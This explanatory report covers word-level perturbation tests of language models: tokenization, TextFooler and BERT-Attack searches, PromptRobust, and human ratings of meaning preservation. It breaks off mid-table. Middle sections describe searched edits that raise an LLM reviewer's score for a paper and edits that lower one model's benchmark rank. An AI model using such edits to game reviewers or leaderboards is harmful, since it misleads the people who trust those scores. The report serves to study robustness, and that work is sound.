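# Word-level perturbation tests of large language models: what they measure, what they miss, and how they compare with letter-level and semantic tests

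## What a perturbation test does and what counts as a word-level change

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, using statistical patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known correct answers. Most benchmark questions are correctly spelled, grammatical and worded in only one way, but people who use the models misspell things, leave words out and phrase the same request differently. A perturbation test measures how much such variations affect a model's output. The researcher makes a deliberate change, called a perturbation, to an input text, runs the model on both versions and compares the outputs.

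A word-level test replaces a word with a synonym, deletes it, or swaps it with another word in the text. Some researchers use these tests to estimate how reliable a model will be with ordinary, messy input. Others go further and conclude that a model must have understood the question if it keeps its answer when the wording changes. Whether an unchanged score supports that conclusion depends on which edit the researchers made, how they chose it, and how they counted the answers.

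### One question under seven edits

Take the question "Which is the largest planet in the solar system?"

| Edit | Resulting question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Which is the largest planet in the solar system? | Jupiter |
| Synonym | Which is the biggest planet in the solar system? | Jupiter |
| Deleted word | Which is largest planet in the solar system? | Jupiter |
| Two swapped words | Which is the planet largest in the solar system? | Jupiter |
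| Typo | Which is the largest plnaet in the solar system? | Jupiter |
| Scrambled letters | Wihch is the lgersat pnalet in the saolr ssyetm? | Jupiter |
| Full paraphrase | Of all the planets that orbit the sun, which one has the greatest size? | Jupiter |
| Answer-changing edit | Which is the smallest planet in the solar system? | Mercury |

The visible size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Substituting "biggest" or "smallest" replaces one correctly spelled word with another, so a program that only counted edited words would treat the two edits as equal. Scrambling damages almost every long word in the sentence but doesn't change the correct answer.

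Edits of the same kind can differ in intensity, the share of words or characters changed, and a result is hard to interpret without knowing it. *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) sets intensity at 10, 20 or 33% of the sentence. At the highest setting, swapping turns a sample question about the meaning of the name Veronica into "veronica the is meaning of what in english?", which a reader has to repair before answering. At the lowest setting, synonym replacement and swapping leave the same eight-word question unchanged, because a tenth of eight words is less than one word.

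### Tokens

A synonym and a typo also reach the model in different forms. Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Each token then enters the model as a single symbol. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) points out that such a symbol has no internal structure, so the spelling gets lost at this step: the model receives the vocabulary entry for "planet" and none of its six letters. (The same paper found that models do pick up some knowledge of spelling during training, so the loss is not total.)

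A misspelling that a human reader hardly notices can change a model's input more than a new word does. Common words tend to have their own token, as most of the input words in *Say Anything but This* (2026) did, so replacing "largest" with "biggest" will usually exchange one token for another. A misspelled word is rarely in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives the example of "development", which is a single token. Deleting one letter to get "develoment" produces three tokens ("de", "vel" and "oment"), and inserting one to get "develfopment" produces four ("dev", "elf", "op" and "ment"), including the unrelated English word "elf".

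But a rare synonym may also split into fragments, and some typing errors produce another real word. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), an IBM Research software library that applies one of 68 edits at a time, includes an edit that swaps commonly confused words such as "their" and "there". In one of Tran's examples, this swap turned a right answer wrong without changing the number of tokens, so fragmentation cannot explain the error. To separate the effect of misspelling from that of fragmentation, *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) paired each misspelled word with a correctly spelled one and forced the correct word into the same number of tokens. For example, "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", and its partner "young" becomes "y" and "oung".

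Tokenizers also differ from model to model, so the same typo can change one model's input more than another's. *TokSuite* (2025) observed that tokenizers that favour whole words tend to be more vulnerable to typos, because one wrong character breaks a familiar token into unfamiliar parts, while tokenizers with smaller units split the text more consistently.

### The logic of the test

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states that a reliable system should satisfy *f*(*x*) = *f*(*T*(*x*)), where *f* is the model, *x* is the question and *T* is an edit that preserves meaning. This property, called invariance, means that the model's answer stays the same when the wording changes but the correct answer does not. If a model answers "Jupiter" to the original question and "Saturn" to the version with "biggest", something other than the question's meaning must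 have decided at least one of those answers.

That inference holds under two conditions. The first is that the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, defines a meaning-preserving edit as one that keeps the expected answer the same and removes no information needed to reach it. This is looser than the everyday idea of having the same meaning (a question full of typos qualifies), but a judge can check it case by case.

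The other condition is that the model would give the same answer if asked the unedited question again. Many models choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Faghih and colleagues turned this randomness off. Romanou and colleagues ran each item only once, so they treat the variation they measured as an upper bound on what the edits caused.

An unchanged answer supports much less, because either understanding or a shortcut would produce it. The words "largest", "planet" and "solar system" may be enough to produce "Jupiter" in any order. If so, swapping two of them doesn't make the question harder. A model that answered "Jupiter" to every question about planets would be invariant across the first seven rows of the table above. Only the last row would reveal the problem, because it tests sensitivity, which means changing the answer when an edit changes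 the correct answer. The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Romanou and colleagues test only invariance.

### Searched and random changes

Researchers can pick the words to edit by chance, without consulting the model. This is a random change. Alternatively an algorithm can look for the edit that damages the model's output, which makes it a searched change. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, write the search as an optimisation problem:

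$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}\big[f([P+\delta,\, x]),\, y\big]$$

Here *P* is an instruction, *x* is a question or other item from the dataset *D*, and *y* is its correct answer. The edit is δ, and *C* is the set of permitted edits, such as replacements by similar words. *L* is the loss, a penalty that grows as the model's output departs from *y*. The algorithm tries permitted edits and looks for the one with the highest total loss.

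*Adv-BERT* (2020) shows how much the choice of target matters. This early experiment tested BERT, a language model far smaller than current ones, on labelling sentences as positive or negative. BERT got 92.9% right without typos and 86.1% with one typo in a randomly chosen word. One typo of the same kind lowered accuracy to 69.0% when placed in the word to which the model's error was most sensitive, but only to 91.7% in the word to which it was least sensitive. From seven typos upwards, however, random typos did more damage than targeted ones, for which accuracy levelled off at 53%. A search can miss the most damaging edit because it finds only the worst one its procedure can reach.

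A damaging edit found by search shows that such an edit exists within the permitted set, but gives little evidence of how often an ordinary user would make one. Random changes estimate that frequency, though only roughly, because real typing errors are not random. The word "adversarial" can obscure this difference. It strictly refers to searched edits, but Zhu and colleagues also apply "adversarial prompt" to plausible user errors, which they concede is a "slight abuse of terminology".

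In the formula, the edit changes the instruction, *P*, and leaves *x* untouched. In a sentiment task, the instruction might be "Classify the following sentence as positive or negative". The same instruction precedes every sentence in the dataset, so one badly chosen word in it can cause hundreds of wrong answers. An edit to a question affects only the answer to that question. Zhu and colleagues edit instructions, while Wang and colleagues and Romanou and colleagues edit questions. "Prompt" means the instruction in *PromptRobust* but the user's question in the work of Wang and colleagues.

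### Drops, drop rates and flips

Suppose a model scores 80% on the clean questions and 72% on the edited ones. The absolute drop is 8 percentage points. The drop rate divides that fall by the clean score:

$$\text{drop rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{score after the edit}}{\text{clean score}} = 1 - \frac{72}{80} = 10\%$$

A weaker model that falls from 40% to 32% also loses 8 points, but its drop rate is 20%. A negative drop rate means the edit improved the score.

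Zhu and colleagues report drop rates because their tasks use different scoring scales, while Romanou and colleagues report points. Wang and colleagues also compute drop rates, but their open questions have no single correct wording, so they use scores from a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score answers numerically. A 10% drop in that score does not mean that 10% fewer answers are correct. Guessing also distorts comparisons. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random still gets about 25% right, so a fall from 80% to 25% is a drop rate of only 69%, even though the model is doing no better than chance.

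Both measures compare averages, so they hide changes in individual answers that cancel out. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and an edit turns 10 of those answers wrong and 8 of the other 20 right, accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, even though 18 answers have changed. Such changes are called flips. The true count may be higher, because the model may have switched from one wrong answer to another on some of the 12 questions it still gets wrong.

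In real models, accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's result on the original question with its most frequent result across several paraphrases. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, the accuracy of one small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, did not change, but the two results differed on 23.12% of the questions. Answers were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of these differences may be changes between a wrong answer and no answer, which don't affect accuracy. Tran reports something similar in a preview of an ongoing study. Swapping commonly confused words caused almost no net change in accuracy on any model, but changed around fifty answers on each.

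Gains and losses nearly cancel, which is surprising because a model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and only one of the other options can correct a wrong answer. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) offers an explanation based on models that engineers had compressed by storing their numbers less precisely. Compression changes the model rather than the text, but gains and losses are counted the same way. When a model is wrong, its preferred option tends to have a smaller lead in probability over the runner-up. Wrong answers therefore change more easily, and they change to the correct option slightly more often than chance would predict. Together, these effects make gains roughly equal to losses.

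That narrow lead also matters when the text is edited. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French inputs and found that right answers turned wrong mostly where the top two options had been close before the edit. Some flips therefore probably happen because the model was nearly guessing, and they are weak evidence that it misread the changed words. A low flip rate can also mislead. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which studied the order of options in multiple-choice questions, notes that an item with the same wrong answer every time never flips.

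### Conflicting labels

Studies do not agree on what "word-level" covers.

| Study | Where it files misspellings | Where it files replacement by a similar word | What else it calls word-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | word-level | word-level | swapping words |
| Romanou and colleagues | word-level | paraphrasing | splitting and merging words, extra spaces, deleting very common words |
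| Tran | word-level | word-level | the same spacing and deletion edits, dropped apostrophes, British spellings and others |
| Zhu and colleagues | character-level | word-level | nothing |

The "word-level" figure in *PromptRobust* covers word replacements, whereas the one in *Brittlebench* covers a group made up largely of typos and stray spaces. Of the six edits in the *Brittlebench* group, only the deletion of common words such as "the" and "of" removes whole words and leaves the spelling of the rest unchanged. Tran warns that "typos" in one study may not be the same edit as "typos" in another, and the settings do differ. Romanou and colleagues by default give each word a 50% chance of a typo, whereas the heaviest setting of Wang and colleagues affects a third of the sentence.

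From here on, this report labels each perturbation by the edit made, even if the original study used a different label. A word-level change replaces, deletes or moves whole words and leaves their spelling intact. A letter-level change inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters inside words, which includes typos, scrambled letters and words split by a stray space. Extra or missing spaces between words are called spacing changes. A semantic perturbation is defined by its effect on meaning: it either rewords a text and keeps the meaning, or changes the correct answer. These categories can overlap. For example, replacing "largest" with "smallest" is a word-level change that is also a semantic perturbation, because the model should now give a different answer.

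## Experiments that search for the most damaging word

TextFooler and BERT-Attack, two algorithms that predate chat models, still supply the word-level edits for tests of much newer systems. Their designers aimed them at classifiers, models that learn a single task and answer with one label from a short list, such as "positive" or "negative". A classifier also gives each label a confidence score, which makes it possible to search for damaging edits. If an edit lowers the correct label's score, the model is closer to a mistake even if its answer hasn't changed yet, so the algorithm can keep that edit and add more.

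### How TextFooler works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler to attack a model from the outside. The algorithm has no access to the model's internal calculations. It sends the model altered versions of a text, reads the scores that come back and proceeds as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn, measures how far the score of the correct label falls, and ranks the words by the size of that fall.
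2. It takes the highest-ranked word and looks up as many as 50 possible replacements. It finds them with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words in such a way that synonyms have similar numbers.
3. It rejects any replacement that is a different part of speech from the original word. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and has a separate program, the Universal Sentence Encoder, compare the new sentence with the original. If the two are not similar enough, it rejects that candidate as well.
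4. It runs the model on every version that is left. If at least one of them changes the model's answer, TextFooler keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score the most and returns to step 2 with the next word in the ranking.

For a text *X* with the correct label *y*, the ranking in step 1 uses the importance score

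$$I(w_i) = F_y(X) - F_y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

where *F<sub>y</sub>* is the model's score for the correct label and the second term is that score after the deletion of the word *w<sub>i</sub>*. If the deletion alone changes the model's answer, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the new label's score, which moves the word further up the ranking. They also take very common words such as "the" and "when" off the list, because replacing them would damage the grammar.

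One of their examples is a line from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced three of the twelve words, which changed a small classifier's output from negative to positive. The table below shows the real replacements, but the scores and the order of the replacements are invented to show how the search could have found them.

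| Replacement | Importance of the original word | Score for "negative" afterwards | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.95 | start with the highest-ranked word |
| "contrived" → "engineered" | 0.35 | 0.78 | keep it and go on |
| "totally" → "fully" | 0.20 | 0.61 | keep it and go on |
| "situations" → "circumstances" | 0.12 | 0.44 | the answer is now "positive": stop |

No single replacement in this example changes the answer. The search succeeds because it combines small drops in the score and discards the candidates that lower it less. If "artificial" had left the score at 0.90, TextFooler would have used "engineered" instead.

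### How BERT-Attack differs

TextFooler looks up synonyms without regard to the rest of the sentence, so it can pick the wrong sense of a word. In one example from Jin and colleagues, it replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows ransom money to another man. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) addressed this problem by using the language model BERT to propose replacements. BERT learned to predict hidden words from the words around them, so its suggestions depend on the context.

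BERT-Attack ranks words almost as TextFooler does, but it replaces each word with a placeholder instead of deleting it. It then gives BERT the complete sentence and collects the words that BERT rates as most likely at each position. The original words stay visible in this step because if the algorithm hid "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well, and the suggestion would have little to do with the original meaning. A single run of BERT yields candidates for every position, which makes the method fast.

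BERT's tokenizer splits rare words into several tokens, so replacing them takes an extra step. With *K* candidates for each of *t* tokens, there are *K<sup>t</sup>* possible combinations. BERT-Attack lists them all, turns them back into words and ranks them by the likelihood BERT assigns them.

Li and colleagues filter candidate words less strictly than TextFooler does. They drop very common words and require a minimum sentence similarity, but they do not check the part of speech. In sentiment tasks they also remove antonyms using a dictionary, since "good" and "bad" fit the same contexts and BERT does not distinguish them. As in TextFooler, the search then tries the candidates for one word, keeps the most harmful one, moves to the next word, and stops when the model's answer changes. In one favourable film review, it changed "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend", and the classifier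 relabelled the review as negative.

### Results on the early classifiers

Both teams attacked copies of BERT that they had trained separately for each task. For three of the tasks, the table shows the average text length, the share of words each algorithm changed, and the number of queries it made to the model per text.

| Task | Length in words | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack |
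|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% (6.1% of words, 1,134 queries) | 11.4% (4.4% of words, 454 queries) |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% (22.0% of words, 357 queries) | 10.6% (15.4% of words, 213 queries) |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% (11.7% of words, 4,403 queries) | 15.5% (1.1% of words, 1,558 queries) |

The 11% is the share of film reviews that the model classified correctly at first and on which the search then failed to find a damaging edit. Unlike ordinary accuracy, this figure can fall far below the 50% that a classifier would get by guessing between "positive" and "negative".

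BERT-Attack needed to change only about ten words in a typical 885-word news article to make the classifier mislabel it. Li and colleagues conclude that, unlike people, the classifiers use only a handful of words to classify long texts. A perturbation test should expose this shortcut, which can let a classifier score 98% on clean articles without using most of their content.

Much of the damage depends on which words are replaced. Jin and colleagues repeated their attack on randomly chosen words, replacing the same share of words and still searching for the most damaging synonyms. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy after the attack was 68.3% instead of 11.5%. On news topics it was 80.8% instead of 12.5%, and on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another it was 59.2% instead of 4.0%. Someone who saw only the random version could easily have overestimated how well BERT grasped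 the news articles, because it still classified four in five correctly with more than a fifth of their words replaced.

Li and colleagues found that the order in which the attack changes words had a smaller effect. On another sentence-pair task, accuracy after the attack was 7.9% when BERT-Attack started with the most important words, 20.2% when it took words in random order, and 27.2% when it started with the least important. The effect was probably smaller because their search could compensate by changing more words. It changed 8.8% of words when it started with the most important, 12.2% in random order, and 15.0% in reverse order.

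Many of the damaging edits worked only on the model for which the search had found them. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT long film reviews that had fooled one of two simpler classifiers, it labelled about nine in ten correctly. Edits to short sentence pairs fooled BERT more often, and it labelled only 59% to 68% of those pairs correctly. Training BERT on altered texts helped a little. Its accuracy rose from 11.5% to 18.7% under TextFooler on short film reviews and from 7.9% to 23.1% under BERT-Attack on sentence pairs, so the searches still succeeded most of the time.

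### PromptRobust: the same search applied to instructions

The largest comparison of word-level and letter-level changes found by search is *PromptRobust*, which Zhu and colleagues first released in 2023 as PromptBench. They took algorithms that others had designed to alter a review or a news article and used them to alter only the instruction in front of it. Each candidate instruction therefore has to be tested on a whole set of questions, and a search took about 100 passes through the dataset on average.

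The 13 datasets cover eight tasks: sentiment, grammatical correctness, duplicate sentences, inference from one sentence to another, multiple-choice knowledge questions, reading comprehension, translation and mathematics. For each dataset, Zhu and colleagues wrote instructions that describe the task ("Evaluate the sentiment of the given text") and instructions that assign a role ("In the role of a sentiment analysis tool"). They used both kinds with and without three solved examples. From each of the resulting four types they picked the three instructions with the best clean scores and attacked those with seven algorithms on five models, which produced 4,788 altered instructions. (Two models did not take part on four of the datasets. The calculation printed in the paper subtracts these gaps three times over and would give 3,444, but the stated total is right if they count once.)

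| Kind of change | Algorithm | Change to an instruction for a maths task | Average drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | TextFooler | "instructor" → "prof", "answer" → "address" | 0.31 |
| Word replacement | BERT-Attack | "answer" → "sum" | 0.33 |
| Letter-level change | TextBugger | "instructor" → "instructorr" | 0.21 |
| Letter-level change | DeepWordBug | "instructor" → "iestructor", "answer" → "answex" | 0.17 |
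| Rewording | Translation into English from six languages | whole instruction → "Compute the result of" | 0.22 |
| Added text | CheckList | a random string such as "KjPJJ2a7RB" | 0.12 |
| Added text | StressTest | "and false is not true" | 0.11 |

Word replacement did the most damage on average, but part of that damage may come from replacements that change the meaning, such as "address" for "answer". For both word-replacement algorithms, the standard deviation is about as large as the average, so some altered instructions ruined a model's score while others hardly changed it.

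Zhu and colleagues report an average drop of 39% for word replacement in their introduction but 33% in their results section, and they do not explain where the 39% comes from. The table meant to support both figures gives averages of 0.31 for TextFooler and 0.33 for BERT-Attack. The plain means of the 13 dataset figures in that table are higher, at 0.34 and 0.35. Word replacement causes the largest average drop on either calculation. The plain mean for rewording is 0.29, which is well above both letter-level algorithms, whereas the table's average for rewording is roughly level with TextBugger's.

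The comparison does not hold the amount of change constant. TextFooler could try many synonyms for every word in the instruction, and Zhu and colleagues accepted synonyms with a similarity as low as 0.6, whereas Jin and colleagues had required at least 0.7. StressTest could choose from only three endings. An algorithm with more options has a better chance of finding a damaging one, so the ranking in the table partly reflects how widely each algorithm could search.

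#### Differences between models

The averages also combine models that reacted in very different ways.

| Model | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| ChatGPT | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
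| Flan-UL2 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Vicuna and Llama2 had trouble with several of these tasks even with unaltered instructions. Averaged over those instructions, Vicuna labelled only 21% of film-review sentences correctly, when guessing would achieve 50%, and Llama2 got 15% on one of the inference tasks. Scores that low suggest that the models often failed to produce a valid label. Zhu and colleagues attacked only the best instructions, so the scores before the attacks were higher than these averages, but a large drop rate from a low baseline is weak evidence of how a competent model handles synonyms.

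Without these two models, the averages are lower and the gap between word-level and letter-level results is clearer. Across ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the two Flan models, the average drop rate is between 0.2 and 0.25 for each word-replacement algorithm, below 0.1 for each letter-level algorithm and about 0.11 for rewording. These averages probably summarize the experiment better, though four models are a small sample and all are now several generations old.

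GPT-4's overall drop rate of 0.08, averaged over all seven algorithms, comes from instructions that the algorithms had built against ChatGPT. Zhu and colleagues reused them because running the search on GPT-4 would have cost too much. Edits found for one model often fail on another, as the film reviews altered to fool the early classifiers had already shown. When Zhu and colleagues tried ChatGPT's most damaging BERT-Attack instructions on the two Flan models, the drop rates were only 0.05 and 0.08. A search aimed at GPT-4 itself could therefore have found more damaging edits. Even though the instructions were built against ChatGPT, GPT-4 lost more than ChatGPT on sentiment (0.24 against 0.17) and on reading comprehension (0.27 against 0.22). Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe GPT-4 as the more robust of the two on every task.

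#### What goes wrong when the instruction changes

When a model answers wrongly after an edit to the instruction, it may still have understood the question. In one failure that Zhu and colleagues describe, a model that should have labelled a sentence as positive or negative replied "None of the above choices". They scored such answers as wrong, but the model may have judged the sentence correctly and failed only to answer in the required form.

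Another experiment, on GPT-4, supports the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues combined the altered instructions with AdvGLUE, a collection of test items that other researchers had altered to mislead models. GPT-4 averaged 81.5% on five tasks with clean items and clean instructions, and 66.9% with AdvGLUE items and clean instructions. Letter-level changes to the instructions lowered the second figure to 57.8% and 64.3%, while the word-level changes made by TextFooler and BERT-Attack lowered it to 10.7% and 24.6% respectively. On the sentiment items, GPT-4 scored 2% with TextFooler's instructions and 0% with BERT-Attack's. A model that could no longer tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones would still get about half of them right, so a score of zero fits better with an instruction that no longer specified the expected labels.

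Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced the damage. Instructions followed by three examples had an average drop rate of 0.21, compared with 0.33 to 0.34 for instructions alone. The examples show the task and the expected form of the answer, so the model can presumably infer both even when the changed word makes the instruction odd.

### Raising a paper's score

Later studies used the same algorithms for more specific purposes. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Breaking the Reviewer* whether researchers could get a better review of their paper from a language model by making small changes to the text. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-3.1 on 523 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each model scored every paper on eight aspects, such as originality, clarity and soundness.

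A full paper is too long for a search that tries every word. Lin and colleagues therefore had the model review the clean paper first and looked for passages that reappeared in the review. They took these to be the passages the model had focused on and edited only those. They then searched for the edit that raised the sum of the eight scores the most, and counted the edit as a success if the sum rose by at least one point.

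| Algorithm | Kind of change | Success rate across the four models | Average rise in the summed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | word replacement | 85–92% | 3.0–4.7 |
| BERT-Attack | word replacement | 71–90% | 2.4–4.7 |
| DeepWordBug | letter-level change | 81–91% | 2.6–4.4 |
| PuncAttack | added punctuation | 77–87% | 2.5–4.1 |
| StyleAdv | sentences rewritten in another style | 82–92% | 2.9–4.7 |

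Unlike in *PromptRobust*, word replacement has almost no advantage here over misspellings, and stray punctuation is nearly as effective as both. This pattern makes more sense if almost any disturbance can change the score and the search keeps those that raise it. It would be hard to explain if the models were reacting to the meaning of particular words.

The success rates make the score changes look larger than they are. A one-point rise in the sum means that one of the eight aspects went up by one point, and the largest average rise, 4.7, amounts to about 0.6 points per aspect. The search also keeps the highest score from about 25 to 70 queries. If a model's scores vary from one run to the next, the highest of 50 scores will usually exceed the first even when the edits have no effect. Lin and colleagues did confirm with a statistical test that scores were higher after the attack, but the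 test compared the first score with the best of many, so it cannot separate the effect of the edits from the effect of selecting the highest score. Scoring the unedited paper the same number of times would separate the two.

### Lowering one model's rank

In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) looked for edits that lower one model's score without lowering its competitors'. Anyone who controls a benchmark's wording could use such edits to reorder a leaderboard. They tested the edits on 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 academic and professional subjects. The search could alter the question and the instruction but not the answer options. It used the probabilities a model assigned to the letters A to D the way TextFooler uses a classifier's scores.

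The three models were small and open. Qwen2-7B answered 74% of the clean questions correctly, Llama-3.1-8B 69% and Mistral-7B 59%. The researchers used BAE to replace words and DeepWordBug to change letters. BAE, like BERT-Attack, uses BERT to propose the new words.

| Model under attack | Fall after word replacement | Fall after letter-level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12 points | 12 points |
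| Qwen2-7B | 22 points | 15 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 points | 8 points |

The models not under attack lost 5 to 9 points from the same word replacements and at most 5 from the letter-level changes. Qwen2-7B had ranked first, but the attack on it lowered its score to 52%, behind Llama-3.1-8B at 60% and just ahead of Mistral-7B at 51%.

Dubrovsky and colleagues then allowed the search to accept an edit only if the target model got the question wrong and the other two still got it right. When word replacement targeted Mistral-7B under this rule, its score fell by 13 points, while Qwen2-7B's score did not change and Llama-3.1-8B's rose by 2 points. They also trained a paraphrasing model to do the same by rewording whole questions. It lowered the score of a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 10 points and barely changed the competitors' scores.

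Two inconsistencies weaken the findings about words and letters. Dubrovsky and colleagues write that letter-level noise has little effect, but in their own results it lowered the target's score by 8 to 15 points, and for Mistral-7B it did as much damage as word replacement. In a further experiment on models of different sizes, they report that when Qwen2-7B was the target, word replacement lowered its score by only 5 points, compared with 22 in the main experiment. They don't explain the difference.

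Selective edits make it harder to infer understanding from a score. If three models of similar size answer the same question correctly, and a synonym that leaves the question intact makes only one of them fail, then the models must have relied on different features of the text. Their scores on the unedited text do not show this difference. How far this holds for the best current models is unknown, because the newest models in any of these searches date from early 2025 or before. Newer models are missing partly because a search may need hundreds of queries for every text. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE in their original form also need the model's scores for each possible answer, which companies do not always reveal.

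### From "an edit exists" to "users will make it"

A search can find a damaging edit almost every time even when users hardly ever make one, because a search gets many attempts and a user gets one. Suppose that each possible replacement has a 2% chance of changing the model's answer, independently of the others. A user who happens to make one of these replacements gets a different answer one time in fifty. An algorithm that tries 100 of them finds at least one that works with a probability of

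$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

The same model would then keep 98% of its answers in a test with single random replacements, but only 13% in a test that searches for a damaging one. This calculation is only an illustration, because real replacements are not independent and TextFooler combines them instead of trying each one alone. Still, a model can have an accuracy of 13% after an attack even if ordinary rewording rarely changes its answers.

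Which of the two figures matters depends on who writes the text. An author who wants a favourable review has a motive to run the search, can do so privately, and needs only one version that works. What matters then is whether a damaging edit exists, not how often one occurs by accident. The same is true for someone who wants to manipulate a leaderboard.

Zhu and colleagues write that they wanted to simulate the slips and word choices of ordinary users, not to attack the models, and searching for the most damaging word is a poor way to do that. A teacher might well write "prof" instead of "instructor", but hardly anyone would ask a model to "calculate the address" to a maths problem. TextFooler chose "address" because it hurt the model's performance. The worst wording of an instruction is still worth studying, since one instruction may be used for thousands of questions. But how much a developer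 should worry also depends on how likely people are to choose such a wording, which a drop rate of 0.31 or 0.33 does not measure.

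## Human ratings of whether a changed text still means the same

A word-level test is valid only if the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. If a model fails when told to "calculate the address" to a maths problem, the edit may be the cause, because it changed the meaning of the request. TextFooler and BERT-Attack use automatic similarity scores to check for such changes. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports that in the original evaluations, only two people rated TextFooler's output and three rated BERT-Attack's. Later teams recruited more raters and found many unsound edits, but the number depends heavily on what they asked the raters to judge.

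### Asking about similarity or about meaning

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) suspected that several earlier studies had not measured whether the meaning stayed the same, because they had asked raters how "similar" two texts were. People tend to call two passages similar when only a few words differ. For example, "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" shares seven of its eight words with Shakespeare's line but has a different meaning.

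Morris and colleagues therefore asked people whether they agreed with a plainer statement: "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." Ten crowd workers rated each edit from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers wanted an average of at least 4. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of an older algorithm, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. On average, only about five of the ten workers picked the same option, so the result for any single edit is unreliable.

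In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues had workers rate individual word replacements made by TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. For each algorithm, workers saw 100 word pairs on their own and another 100 inside a short fragment of the text, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning. In a trial run, many workers agreed that "bad" could replace "good". The researchers then added a note explaining that two words can fit the same sentence without meaning the same thing, and included control pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" to catch careless workers.

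When workers could see the surrounding words, 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. The average rating for PWWS fell from 3.83 to 2.70 with this context, while TextFooler's fell only from 3.88 to 3.47. The WordNet synonyms that PWWS uses often looked reasonable alone but had the wrong sense for the sentence.

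### From one word to a whole text

Most successful attacks replace several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every replacement in it is acceptable. They estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

where *p*(*i*) is the share of successful attacks that replace exactly *i* words, *N* is the largest number of words an attack may replace, and *q* is the share of single replacements that raters accept. With *q* at 0.24, an attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance is about 6% with two words and about 1% with three. Averaged over the attacks that the algorithms really made, the result is around 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. This is the source of the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

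The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues concede that they are not, but argue that the formula therefore overestimates the share of valid attacks, partly because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with many changes even if each change is fine by itself. The formula could also underestimate that share. Some texts have many words with close synonyms and others have few, so acceptable replacements may cluster. In the extreme case, where 24% of texts received only good replacements and the rest only bad ones, 24% of the attacks would be valid however many words they replaced. The estimate of 4% is therefore much less certain than the single-word ratings used to calculate it.

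### Damaged meaning, same answer

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 adults whether reviews of films and services, each at most 50 words long, were positive or negative. Nine word-replacement algorithms had altered some of the reviews, and each altered review had made a classifier give the wrong label. Participants correctly labelled 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. They present the remaining 28% of altered reviews as ones whose meaning the edits had changed for human readers. But participants also mislabelled 11% of the unedited reviews, so the edits account for only about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

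Four of the nine algorithms are the ones that Hauser and colleagues tested:

| Algorithm | Source of new words | Single replacements rated above 5 out of 7 (Hauser and colleagues) | Altered reviews that people labelled correctly (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
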